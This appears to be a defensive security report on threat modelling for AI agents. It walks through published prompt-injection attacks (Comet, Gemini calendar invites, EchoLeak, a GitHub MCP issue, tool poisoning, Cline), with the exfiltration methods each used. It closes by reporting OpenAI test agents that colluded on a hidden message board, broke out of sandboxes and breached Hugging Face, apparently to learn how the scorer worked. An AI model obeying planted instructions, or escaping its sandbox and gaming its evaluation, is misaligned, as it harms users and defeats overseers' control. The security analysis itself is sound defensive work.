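A threat model describes the system as it was on the day of the review. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) names four kinds of change that call for an update: a new component, a new trust zone (a group of components behind the same boundaries), a new type of actor, and a new connection between zones. It recommends examining the security effects of each significant change before developers merge it. The team can keep the threat model in the same repository as the code and make a named person responsible for it.

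Giving an agent a new tool adds at least one row to the privilege matrix and may create new routes between writers, so the reviewer has to compare the tool with every existing one. A new data source adds an input surface, along with everyone who can write to it. A new user role changes what some writers may do alone, so actions that were harmless when staff took them may become findings when contractors can take them.

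Switching to a new model from the same supplier doesn't change the triples, but testers have to measure the rates of obedience again. If the new model comes from another supplier, the diagram also changes, because customers' data goes to a different company. A model that can read images may add an input surface, since customers could put instructions in a photograph attached to a ticket.

Checks triggered by code changes can miss a supplier rewriting a tool's description or an administrator widening an account's rights, because neither requires the organisation to merge code. The organisation needs a separate check of tool descriptions and effective permissions, on a schedule or whenever a supplier announces an update.

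### Where the published guidance agrees and differs

Microsoft, Trail of Bits and the six agencies recommend that teams model threats before deployment, limit what the agent can do, and revisit the threat model as the system changes. Microsoft also recommends that the engineering, product and design teams share the work. The agencies also want regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges.

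OWASP's approach relies more on a list of known threats. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the threats from OWASP's earlier agent guide to systems in which several agents work together. A list is quick to use and includes attacks a team may never have seen, but a team that relies only on a list could miss an attack route peculiar to its own system. The six agencies recommend OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They caution, however, that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models both concentrate on weaknesses in language models, so they may omit some attacks specific to agents.

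The methods also take different amounts of time. MAESTRO's *Quickstart* offers a first threat model in 30 minutes, with or without an automated tool. It allows five minutes each for the business context, the layers, the trust boundaries and the fixes, and ten for the main threats. That may be enough time to notice that strangers can write to an agent that issues refunds, but it is hardly enough to test what each account can actually do.

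The deepest disagreement is over what to examine. TRAIL works through connections one at a time and then combines them. Like Schneider, the agencies consider component-level analysis insufficient for agents. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. An analyst using STPA starts with the losses the organisation cannot accept, maps who controls what, and asks when each controlling action would be unsafe. For `issue_refund`, unsafe cases would include a refund that no authorised person wanted and one that the agent issues twice because the first confirmation arrived late.

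The duplicate refund can happen without an attacker, so a list of triples would probably not include it. Microsoft asks teams to consider accidents too, such as staff accepting a wrong answer because the design makes errors hard to notice. The agencies give the example of an agent that has to keep a system running and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Triples are a method for finding misuse of authority, so an audit that also has to cover accidents needs a second method.

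The agencies also give the strictest advice on deployment. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to expand the agents' access in stages. The support agent reads home addresses and moves money, so under this advice the shop should start with a version that only searches help articles.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still collecting opinions in spring 2026. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative had deadlines for taking part in March and April, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common request, made by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than create a new one. The six agencies take the same view and place agent security within ordinary cyber security.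 TRAIL already works this way to some extent, since it sorts its findings by the categories in NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

### What studies of practice report

Two studies give some idea of how teams actually do threat modelling, as opposed to what guidance recommends, but neither concerned AI agents.

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) taught centre of gravity analysis, a military planning technique, to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. The participants applied it to their own work, and 30 days later 20 of them reported using threat modelling regularly. After 120 days, defences they had designed had blocked 541 unique intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts. The work had also led to repairs of three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers.

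The second set of results is stronger evidence than the first because it doesn't depend on participants' self-reports. But this was a case study of one organisation, so it cannot show how many of those attacks the same people would have stopped by using a different method or by spending the same hours on other security work.

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) held semi-structured interviews with practitioners at large Dutch organisations for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. Interviewees valued threat modelling both for finding threats and for making developers more aware of security. They thought developers' own motivation mattered more than compulsion. They had trouble setting the scope, getting architecture documents, extending the practice to many teams and following up on the results.

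Those difficulties fall mostly at the beginning and end of an audit, while much of the published advice is about the analysis in between. Agents could make both stages harder, because the architecture documents have to cover prompts and tool descriptions that change often, and following up means repeating tests whose results vary.

Researchers cannot tell from interviews how common a practice is unless they choose a representative sample, and people who agree to discuss threat modelling may well do more of it than other practitioners. Interviewees may also describe the official procedure rather than what happened under a deadline. The accounts of agent reviews from NCC Group, Trail of Bits and Microsoft have a further weakness, because all three companies sell security services or products. None of these sources can be used to count the threats a team missed, because the team doesn't know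 about them. To estimate that number, a researcher would have to compare the team's list with an independent review of the same system or with attacks that later succeeded.

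## What published audits of agent products found

Few companies publish security audits of their agents. Two articles from Trail of Bits cover browsers with a built-in agent, an academic team has examined Google's Gemini assistants, and NCC Group has outlined some of its client work.

### Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, with an assistant in a sidebar. The assistant can read the current page and the browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch. The firm ran the tests in April 2025 and described them in February 2026 in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

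The auditors began with a threat model that had two main trust zones. One was the user's machine, which held browser profiles, browsing data and cookies (small files that keep a person logged in to websites). The other was Perplexity's servers, which held the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching browser history created data paths between the zones, and the auditors looked for ways to send private data along them.

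The auditors built five working attacks. In each, the user asks the assistant to summarise a page that an attacker controls, and the assistant sends the contents of the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server. In the simplest attack, the attacker writes on the page that its content is spread over several addresses and that a summary needs all of them. One of those addresses is on the attacker's site but redirects to Gmail. Because the user is logged in, the assistant receives her emails and treats them as a missing part of the page. It then writes the emails into another address, which supposedly joins the parts together. When it opens that address, the attacker's server receives the emails.

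The attacks planted text that posed as directions for summarising the page, a security check, a system message or a user message, and they often combined these techniques. One attack needed two pages. Text on the first posed as a correction from the user and claimed to authorise sharing personal data with the attacker's site, and the second relied on that false permission.

Another attack worked only because the auditors had accidentally made spelling mistakes in a fake system warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent. A tester who had tried only the corrected version might have marked the triple as safe.

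The redirect also shows how a privilege matrix can understate a tool's access. The page-fetching tool effectively had access to every site where the user was logged in, so its entry for data reached should have included her inbox. A developer might instead describe the tool as reading public web pages.

Trail of Bits made five recommendations:

- Model threats before deployment, including those specific to AI.
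- Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate trust levels.
- Test regularly with a library of injection techniques.
- Give the agent only the permissions its main job requires.
- Validate and monitor the model's input like any other untrusted input.

Limiting permissions is the most dependable of these measures once the model has obeyed an attacker, but it is awkward for a browser assistant, whose main job is to use whatever site its owner wants.

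### Perplexity's fixes and later findings

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company find and close the gaps before launch. Perplexity's browser, Comet, came out in July 2025, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing such browsers. In August, the browser company Brave reported that indirect prompt injection still worked on Comet.

Chaikin and Sahib described Brave's finding in *Agentic Browser Security*. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, an attacker could hide commands in a page or a comment and, when the user asked for a summary, steal email addresses and one-time passwords. Brave was building a competing agent, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but the attack path closely resembles the one in the audit. Perplexity may have blocked the five attacks it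 knew about while still letting text from a summarised page trigger the same tools.

Brave later found another input surface in Comet: screenshots that users paste in. Willison reports that the model could read and follow image text that was too faint for people to see.

Perplexity has since released BrowseSafe, a program that scans web pages for planted instructions. The company says BrowseSafe detects 91% of attacks, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 35% for a smaller detector, PromptGuard-2. An attack that BrowseSafe misses would succeed only if the model then followed the planted instruction. Attacks change over time, so a later benchmark, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), labels each planted instruction with the date it was detected in production.

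Comet also asks for confirmation before sensitive actions. Evoke Security (2025) lists sending an email, changing a calendar and placing an order as examples. The attacks in the audit instead had Comet read a page and open a web address, so the confirmation would help only if Perplexity treated one of those steps as sensitive.

### Four zones and four kinds of crossing

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described attacks on several such browsers. The makers declined coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher and a manufacturer agree on when and how to publish a flaw. The article therefore names no products and reports no fixes from them.

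It uses a more detailed threat model than the Comet article, with four trust zones. The chat context contains the conversation and the agent loop. Third-party servers run the language model if the browser's maker rents the model. Each website the user visits is a separate browsing origin, with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages. Separating the websites matters because the Comet attacks moved data from one site to another.

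Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements of data into four classes:

| Class | Where the data moves | Tools that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network to chat context | Fetching a page, attaching a PDF |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Browsing origin to chat context, and often on to the model's supplier | Reading an account page or the browsing history |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Chat context to browsing origin | Logging the user in, adding to the history |
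| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Chat context to external network | Anything that can make a web request |

INJECTION alone can mislead the user. The testers planted a document that made an agent claim Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. When the user asked for a summary of the document, the agent described it as a text about butterflies.

A leak needs at least one more class. Suppose the user has mentioned her name in the chat and then opens an attacker's document. The planted text enters the context window (INJECTION) and leads the agent to open a web address containing her name (CTX_OUT). With these two classes alone, the attacker gets only what was already in the chat.

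Adding CTX_IN exposes her other accounts. The planted text first sends the agent to a service where she is logged in. The browser attaches her cookies automatically, the service returns her private page, and the agent copies part of it into the address it opens next. Even a search tool can reveal private data, as when the testers had an agent search for nearby restaurants and the results revealed the user's location.

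REV_CTX_IN allows a less obvious leak. A planted instruction makes the agent open a link that logs the user in to the attacker's account. The user doesn't notice and may enter private information, which the attacker can then read. No tool has read the user's data, so a reviewer looking for a tool that reads private data alongside one that sends it out would miss this attack.

CTX_OUT was hard to block. The testers got around a list of permitted sites by having the agent request a nonexistent address under Wikipedia's domain, with the stolen data as part of the name. The computer has to look up that name on the network, and an attacker who can observe unencrypted lookups can read it. The testers also leaked data through Google searches by adding rare words to the queries, which a website's owner can monitor with Google's reporting tool.

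### The comparison with older web attacks

Trail of Bits compares these attacks with cross-site scripting (XSS) and cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In XSS, a website fails to keep data separate from code, so an attacker's script runs in another person's browser as part of that site. The script may arrive in a link (reflected XSS), or the site may store it, for example in a comment (persistent XSS). In CSRF, one website makes the user's browser send a request to a second site where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the user's cookies, so the second site treats the request as the user's own.

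A planted document that makes the agent give false answers or leak the chat resembles reflected XSS. A malicious direct message on Instagram was the equivalent of persistent XSS. When the user asked for a summary of her page or her latest message, the agent followed the attacker's instructions and collected contact names or parts of other messages. The leak from a second website resembles CSRF because it uses the user's cookies without her consent.

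Trail of Bits calls that leak functionally identical to cross-site request forgery (CSRF), but the agent version can be worse because the agent reads the reply and can send it on. In ordinary CSRF, the attacker can usually trigger an action but not read the reply, because the browser's same-origin policy restricts how one site can access another's data.

### The proposed origin rule

The article's main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. Every page that a tool loads goes on the list, and so does every attachment, with each file counted as a separate origin. The list determines which web requests the agent may make:

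| Origins on the list | Requests allowed |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

The reason for the last row is that nobody can tell which of several origins influenced the model's output.

The rule works well against the simplest Comet attack. The user starts with an empty list and asks for a summary of the attacker's page, so the browser loads the page and lists its origin. The page then directs the browser to another address on the same site, which the rule allows, and that address redirects to Gmail. If the browser checks redirects before following them, it refuses this one. If it follows the redirect first and then adds Gmail to the list, the emails enter the context window. But the list now has two origins, so the agent can make no more requests and can't send the emails to the attacker's server.

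The Instagram attack is harder to stop. The attacker's message and the user's private messages all come from one origin, so the agent is still allowed to send requests to Instagram and could pass the stolen text to the attacker through Instagram's own chat. Unlike a triple, an origin identifies the website but not the person who wrote the text.

The proposal lists only attachments and pages loaded by tools, so it also omits text that the user pastes into the chat. If a pasted paragraph contained a planted instruction, the list would stay empty and all requests would be allowed.

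The rule would also prevent some ordinary browsing. An agent comparing prices could open one shop's website but not a second. Trail of Bits would treat a web search as having several origins and allow it only when the list is empty. After a search, the agent could answer from the results but not open any of them. Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible if well designed, but reports no test of it and says it needs further research.

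For the short term, the firm recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This blocks CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN, but the agent can no longer use the user's accounts unless the user logs in again in that browser.

### Gemini and the calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts and reported the results to Google in February 2025 through its bug bounty programme. They adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing security risks in cars, to list the user's assets and possible attackers (including burglars, employers and spouses) and then score each threat.

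The attacker needs the victim's email address and a way to share something with her, such as an invitation, an email or a document. Her calendar settings determine who can write to this input. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after she responds. The stricter settings keep out many strangers, but a spouse or colleague is a known sender.

Gemini had a central model, the orchestrator, that planned each task and called specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Google had isolated the agents from one another by giving each a private context and allowing only the orchestrator to start another agent.

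The attack went through output the agents were meant to share. The user asked about her upcoming events, and the calendar agent returned their titles, including the attacker's, to the orchestrator. The planted title delayed the next step until the user typed an ordinary word such as "thanks". The orchestrator then called the home agent, which opened the apartment's windows. No agent had to break the isolation rules, because the orchestrator was allowed to read the titles and call the home agent.

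On Android phones, the attack could also reach other apps through Gemini. The assistant joined the attacker's Zoom meeting and streamed the victim's video. It also opened a web address that revealed her approximate location, and another that sent the titles of six of her meetings to an outside server. A privilege matrix for Gemini would therefore need to include the permissions of the apps it can open.

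### Risk scores before and after the fixes

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios, then rated them again on the assumption that Google had adopted a set of fixes:

| Scenarios | Original risk | Risk with the proposed fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming the user's video, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching on lights, locating the user | High | Low |
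| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) are rated high risk or above, although the paper gives 73%. The paper also says it demonstrated all 14, but for disinformation it relies on another researcher's earlier demonstration, and it only describes the worm, which would email itself to the victim's contacts.

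The impact of a threat is its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction. For most of the scenarios, the description in the paper gives

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

which is above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". These factors measure how easy an attack is to attempt, and none of them measures how often Gemini obeys. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of the Zoom attack, notes that asking about the calendar does not guarantee that the planted text will take effect.

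The team reached the lower scores in the last column by reasoning, without carrying out new attacks. It assumed that an attacker facing the fixes would need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the likelihood to 7/6 (about 1.17), just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If preparation took less than a month, the likelihood would be 1.33, and most of the threats now rated medium would be high again.

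The fixes vary in strength. One isolates the agents so that they share only their output with the orchestrator, but Gemini already worked this way when the attacks succeeded. A stronger one prevents the assistant from starting agents or apps after it has read outside data. Brauchler also recommends a stricter design in *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, where the orchestrator chooses which agent to call but never reads what the agents return, so an invitation's title could not reach it.

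Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, better filtering of suspicious web addresses and more detectors for planted instructions. It says it reran the original attacks with many variations and confirmed that the defences held. Google called the attack scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded videos of attacks on the live assistants.

In January 2026, the security firm Miggo reported another leak through a calendar invitation. Çıtak (2026), in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*, says that the researchers got past Gemini's defences with instructions in natural language. According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), Gemini told the user that a time slot was free, but also created a new event with a summary of the user's private meetings in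 the description. The attacker could see that event in many companies' calendars. Google confirmed and mitigated the flaw.

The tool that creates events also sends data out when other people can see the user's calendar. A reviewer might miss this and list it only as a tool that changes the user's own calendar.

### NCC Group and other client work

NCC Group says it has attacked dozens of AI applications, but it has published very little about individual ones. In his Black Hat talk, Brauchler showed three results from client systems. Testers ran their own code and reached an internal cloud environment, obtained administrators' passwords through a system that retrieved company documents, and took control of administrators' sessions. The slides do not name the clients, explain the attack paths or report what the clients fixed.

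Slightly more is public about the passwords. CSO Online quotes Brauchler as saying that the client had not labelled its data by trust level and had given the AI access to the whole organisation's data. The privilege matrix would have shown that access in its column for data reached, whatever the testers typed to get the passwords.

NCC Group concludes that the most damaging flaws come from mistaken assumptions about how the model interacts with the ordinary software around it, and rarely from the model itself. Nobody outside the firm can check this against its client reports, but the three detailed studies fit it, since each attack needed a tool with access that the person who wrote the attack text lacked.

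Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* describes a client's agent much like the online shop's. Customers uploaded a photograph of an invoice, and the agent either issued a refund or sent the case for manual review. Customers could therefore write to the agent's input through the image. Kroll's testers placed text on the image and got a refund approved without manual review.

In a case from the security firm SRLabs, a malformed web request to an AI application produced an error page that contained the administrator's password and the system prompt. A list of triples would probably have missed this, because the leak did not depend on prompt injection, in which planted text passes through the model. An audit of an agent therefore also needs an ordinary review of the software around it.

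### The findings as triples

| Audit | Writer | Action | Privilege level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Author of a page the user asks to summarise | Reading her Gmail and sending it to an outside server | Her logged-in browser session |
| Unnamed browsers | Author of a page, file or message the agent reads | Copying private data from a website into a web request | Her logged-in browser session |
| Gemini | Anyone whose invitation or email reaches her account | Opening windows, streaming video, sending out emails | Her Google account, home devices and phone apps |
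| NCC Group's password case | Not public | Retrieving administrators' passwords | Access to the whole organisation's data |

In all three detailed audits, the agent treated an outsider's text as an instruction. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) found the same weakness in Browser Use, an open-source agent that placed web pages at the end of its prompt without marking them as untrusted.

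The tools in all three also acted with the user's full access, even when her request needed very little of it. A tool does not need her inbox to summarise a web page, or control of her windows to list her meetings. NCC Group's password case is similar, except that the organisation's AI system had the excessive access, rather than one user's session.

The third fault is an outward channel that a reviewer could easily leave off the list. In all three audits, data left through web addresses, and in the unnamed browsers it also left through name lookups and search terms. None of the makers has published its list of channels, so an outsider can't tell which of these the makers had overlooked. But a reviewer who looked only for tools with "send" in their names would have missed most of them.

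The three-out-of-three result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Trail of Bits carried out two of the audits and all three teams were looking for prompt injection. The tests also date from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably follow fewer of the same planted instructions, and the makers may have changed what the tools can access.

### Unpublished audits

A published audit shows that a fault existed in one product at one time. SRLabs calls its own example "One case, not a population". Estimating how common a fault is requires knowing how many agents the auditors examined and how many did not have it. Trail of Bits does not say how many browsers it tested, or how many attempts on Comet failed before five attacks worked.

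The published cases are also a selected group. Perplexity allowed its auditors to publish about ten months after the tests, by which time it could say it had closed the gaps. Other companies may be less willing, especially if they have not fixed the faults. Security firms have little reason to write about an audit that found nothing. These pressures work in opposite directions, so the published cases could make agents look either more or less dangerous than they are.

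CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) reports totals from private tests in which the company Cobalt attacks its clients' systems to find flaws. Cobalt rated 32% of its findings in AI systems as high risk, compared with 13% in its security tests overall. Clients had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of application.

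The 32% is the share of findings rated serious, so it doesn't show how many systems had a serious fault. A client with one serious fault would count as 100% if it had no minor ones and 10% if it had nine. Cobalt's clients also chose to pay for a test, so they may not be typical. The repair rate is more directly useful to an auditor, because it suggests that most of the serious AI faults these tests found were still unfixed when Cobalt counted them.

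## What attacks and incidents reveal about missing writers and channels

Anyone can test a threat model against a disclosed attack by writing the attack as a triple and asking whether a careful team would have listed that triple beforehand. The table gives the triples for three published attacks and one illustrative example.

| Case | Writer | Action | Privilege level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
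| EchoLeak | Anyone who can email an employee | Putting company data into the address of an image that the employee's browser loads | The employee's access to mail, files and chats | Demonstration |
| GitHub issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | Copying private data into a public pull request | The owner's access to all her repositories | Demonstration |
| Poisoned tool description | The tool's supplier | Reading password and key files and passing them to the tool | The user's access to her own files | Illustration |
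| Cline | Anyone with a GitHub account | Running commands on a build machine | Whatever that machine can read or change | Flaw demonstrated; an unauthorised release later reached users |

### EchoLeak and the approved domain

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats, and outsiders cannot log in to it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could still make it leak company data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack works.

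The email reads like a request to a human colleague and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's detector for planted instructions lets it through. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot may retrieve the email along with her own documents. The planted text leads the model to write the most sensitive item in the context window into the address of an image. Her browser loads the image without her clicking on anything, and the address carries the data to the attacker's server.

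The attacker can't choose what she asks, so the email might never enter the context window. The researchers improved their chances by repeating the instructions in one long email under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics.

Microsoft had evidently considered both ends of this attack. Besides the detector, it had a filter that removed outside links from answers and a rule that let the browser load images only from approved domains. The filter missed an alternative way of writing links. The approved domains included Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any web address it was given. The browser therefore sent its request to that service, which then contacted the attacker.

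A careful team could have written this triple. Willison commented in June 2025 that people had already seen attacks of this type in "a dozen different products". But the team would probably have marked the triple as closed, because its diagram would have shown the approved domains as the end of the route. The diagram would have lacked an arrow from the Teams service to the rest of the internet. Ravia's copy of the list has almost 30 different entries, some of which cover whole families of addresses, and to find the arrow the team would have had to check what every service behind them could contact. The researchers first found a weaker route through SharePoint, which required the victim to accept an invitation.

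Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack the first known case of prompt injection weaponised to steal data from an AI system in real use. The attack worked, but they report no evidence that anyone used it outside the research, so it isn't known to have harmed anyone.

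### The GitHub issue and the missing threat model

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the original report of the GitHub attack that Shi and colleagues analysed. The researchers created a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They connected it to Anthropic's Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server, then posted an issue in the game's repository. As Willison quotes it, the issue said that the author deserved more recognition and asked the reader to read the README of every repository the author owned.

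The account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and opened a public pull request (a proposed change to the code) that revealed the owner's salary, a plan to move to South America and information about private projects.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow". A privilege matrix based on the default would list the user as the approver of every call, but for users who chose "Always Allow" it should list nobody.

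Spotting the triple required no special knowledge. Strangers can open issues on a public repository, the owner's login gave access to her private repositories, and anyone can read a pull request on a public project. It is less clear who would have written the triple down. GitHub supplied the server, Anthropic supplied the desktop program, and the owner connected them and chose what the login covered. Only she knew the whole arrangement, and few people draw a data-flow diagram before connecting an app, so there was probably no threat model at all, rather than one with a missing row.

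Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code and said that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. It recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and offers a rule that restricts each session to one repository. The rule would have stopped the demonstration when the agent moved from the game's repository to a private one. It wouldn't help if one repository contained both secrets and issues written by outside contractors, and it would block legitimate work across two repositories. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in recommending them.

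### A tool description as the input surface

The GitHub attack worked even though nobody had tampered with the tools. Invariant Labs contrasts it with tool poisoning, an attack already known by May 2025 in which the MCP tool itself is compromised. An example of tool poisoning is Schneider's dependency checker, which has a description that includes a request for a project's password and key files.

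Suppose a developer connects that checker to a coding agent that can also read files on her computer, then asks the agent to check her project. The harness has already placed the checker's description in the context window, so the model may read the key files with the file-reading tool and pass their contents to the checker, giving the supplier her keys. The attack needs both tools, because the checker can't access her files and the file reader sends nothing out.

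Developers can easily overlook a tool's description as an input surface because it looks like documentation. A rule that checks only what tools return won't cover it. If the online shop added one outside tool to its support agent, the agent would gain two input surfaces, the tool's description and its results, and the supplier could write to both. The grid would grow from 30 cells (six surfaces by five tools) to 48 (eight surfaces by six tools).

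A team that read a complete context window from its logs would see the description and could ask who wrote it. The harness could keep a copy of the approved wording and refuse to load a changed version until someone reviews it. This check would catch a supplier's later changes to a harmless description, but not a malicious instruction that the first reviewer missed.

### Cline and the shared build cache

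Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated workflow in which Claude read each new issue on Cline's GitHub page and helped sort it. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The harness inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt, and the agent could run commands on the machine running the workflow.

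In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a title could make Claude install a package of the attacker's choice, which then ran its own code. He tested this in a copy of the repository and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. After several more attempts to reach the company, he published on 9 February. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's Rizwan (2026) says the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes of publication.

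The agent could read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it could reach directly was the model's API key. But its machine shared a build cache, a store of files that speeds up later builds, with the process that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The release process would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

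Anyone who wrote an issue title was therefore an indirect writer to Cline's releases. Applying the rule for indirect writers would have revealed this, but only if the cache was on the diagram. A team could easily have left it out, because GitHub gives a workflow access to the cache even if the workflow's file never mentions it. GitHub had also made the attack much easier on 20 November 2025, when it began discarding old files as soon as a cache exceeded its limit instead of once a day. An October rating of the attack's difficulty would have been out of date by December, even without any change to Cline's code.

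Cline's repair also failed because, when the company replaced its publishing credentials after Khan's disclosure, somebody deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes the command-line version. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 17 February, an unknown person used it to publish version 2.3.0, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without asking users. About eight hours later, Cline published version 2.4.0 and revoked the token. According to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised version.

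Cline says that the unauthorised release contained no malicious code and that nobody took users' data. The person most likely obtained the token through an attack that began with an issue title, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Khan found signs that somebody had poisoned the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he could not tell whether they got in through an issue title. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* argues that the attacker noticed Khan's public test and copied it before he published.

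A careful team should have caught the first part of this path. Khan notes that Aikido Security had already publicly described the same misconfiguration. Rizwan calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Such access lets a stranger run any command on the company's build machine, which was reason enough to remove the command tool, even if the team did not foresee the cache attack.

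Cline now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens. When it replaces a credential, it tests that the old one has stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

### Agents that write to one another

An outside writer supplies the harmful text in all four cases. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, without an outsider telling them to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

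OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. Some tasks were impossible by mistake.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack for the research organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents appeared to be looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data, and had both the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. Their counts are approximate because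 they relied heavily on AI agents to read the data.

The message board was inside a package store, an internal service that supplied the agents with software. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving notes for one another there in May, using a shared login the company had given them for installing packages. They did not need to exploit a flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the July board also required only the permissions needed to install packages.

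The method could have found this channel. A designer would probably have drawn an arrow from the package store to each agent, because packages move in that direction. A tester who tried to write to the store with the agents' login would have found that it worked, and would have added an arrow from each agent to the store. Under the rule for indirect writers, every agent that can write to the store then counts as a writer to every other agent that reads from it.

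The store also had its own internet connection for downloading packages. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the store, and later exploited other flaws in Hugging Face's systems. A privilege matrix can show that the store was the only barrier between the agents and the internet, even though it can't list unknown flaws. A reviewer could then ask what would happen if the store failed. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective.

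### What changes when the agent is the threat actor

Listing the agent as both a writer and a threat actor covers much of this incident. Brauchler's exercise, which puts an attacker in the model's place, would have drawn attention to the package store without anyone having to predict why an agent might misuse it. But the test for a triple needs to change.

If the writer is the agent itself, *R*(*w*), the set of operations the writer can perform alone, includes everything its login allows. The agents in May had permission to leave a note in the package store, so the test would produce no finding. For an agent, the test should instead use *T*, the set of operations somebody has authorised for the current task, and count an action as a finding if *E*(*a*) contains any operation outside *T*. *T* includes installing a package but not leaving a message for an agent on a different task.

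Someone has to define *T*, which is harder than reading an account's permissions. OpenAI says a developer may want an agent to find unexpected shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. A short list of permitted operations could block useful work, but a vague instruction to stay on task would be hard for a program to enforce.

A separate list of triples for each agent also misses what a group can do. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed on the internet and posted them on the board for other agents to use. The privilege matrix had no row for these credentials because OpenAI had never issued them. A reviewer should assume that the privileges of an agent with internet access include any working credential it can find online. Agents that can reach the same store are best treated as one actor with their combined knowledge and access.

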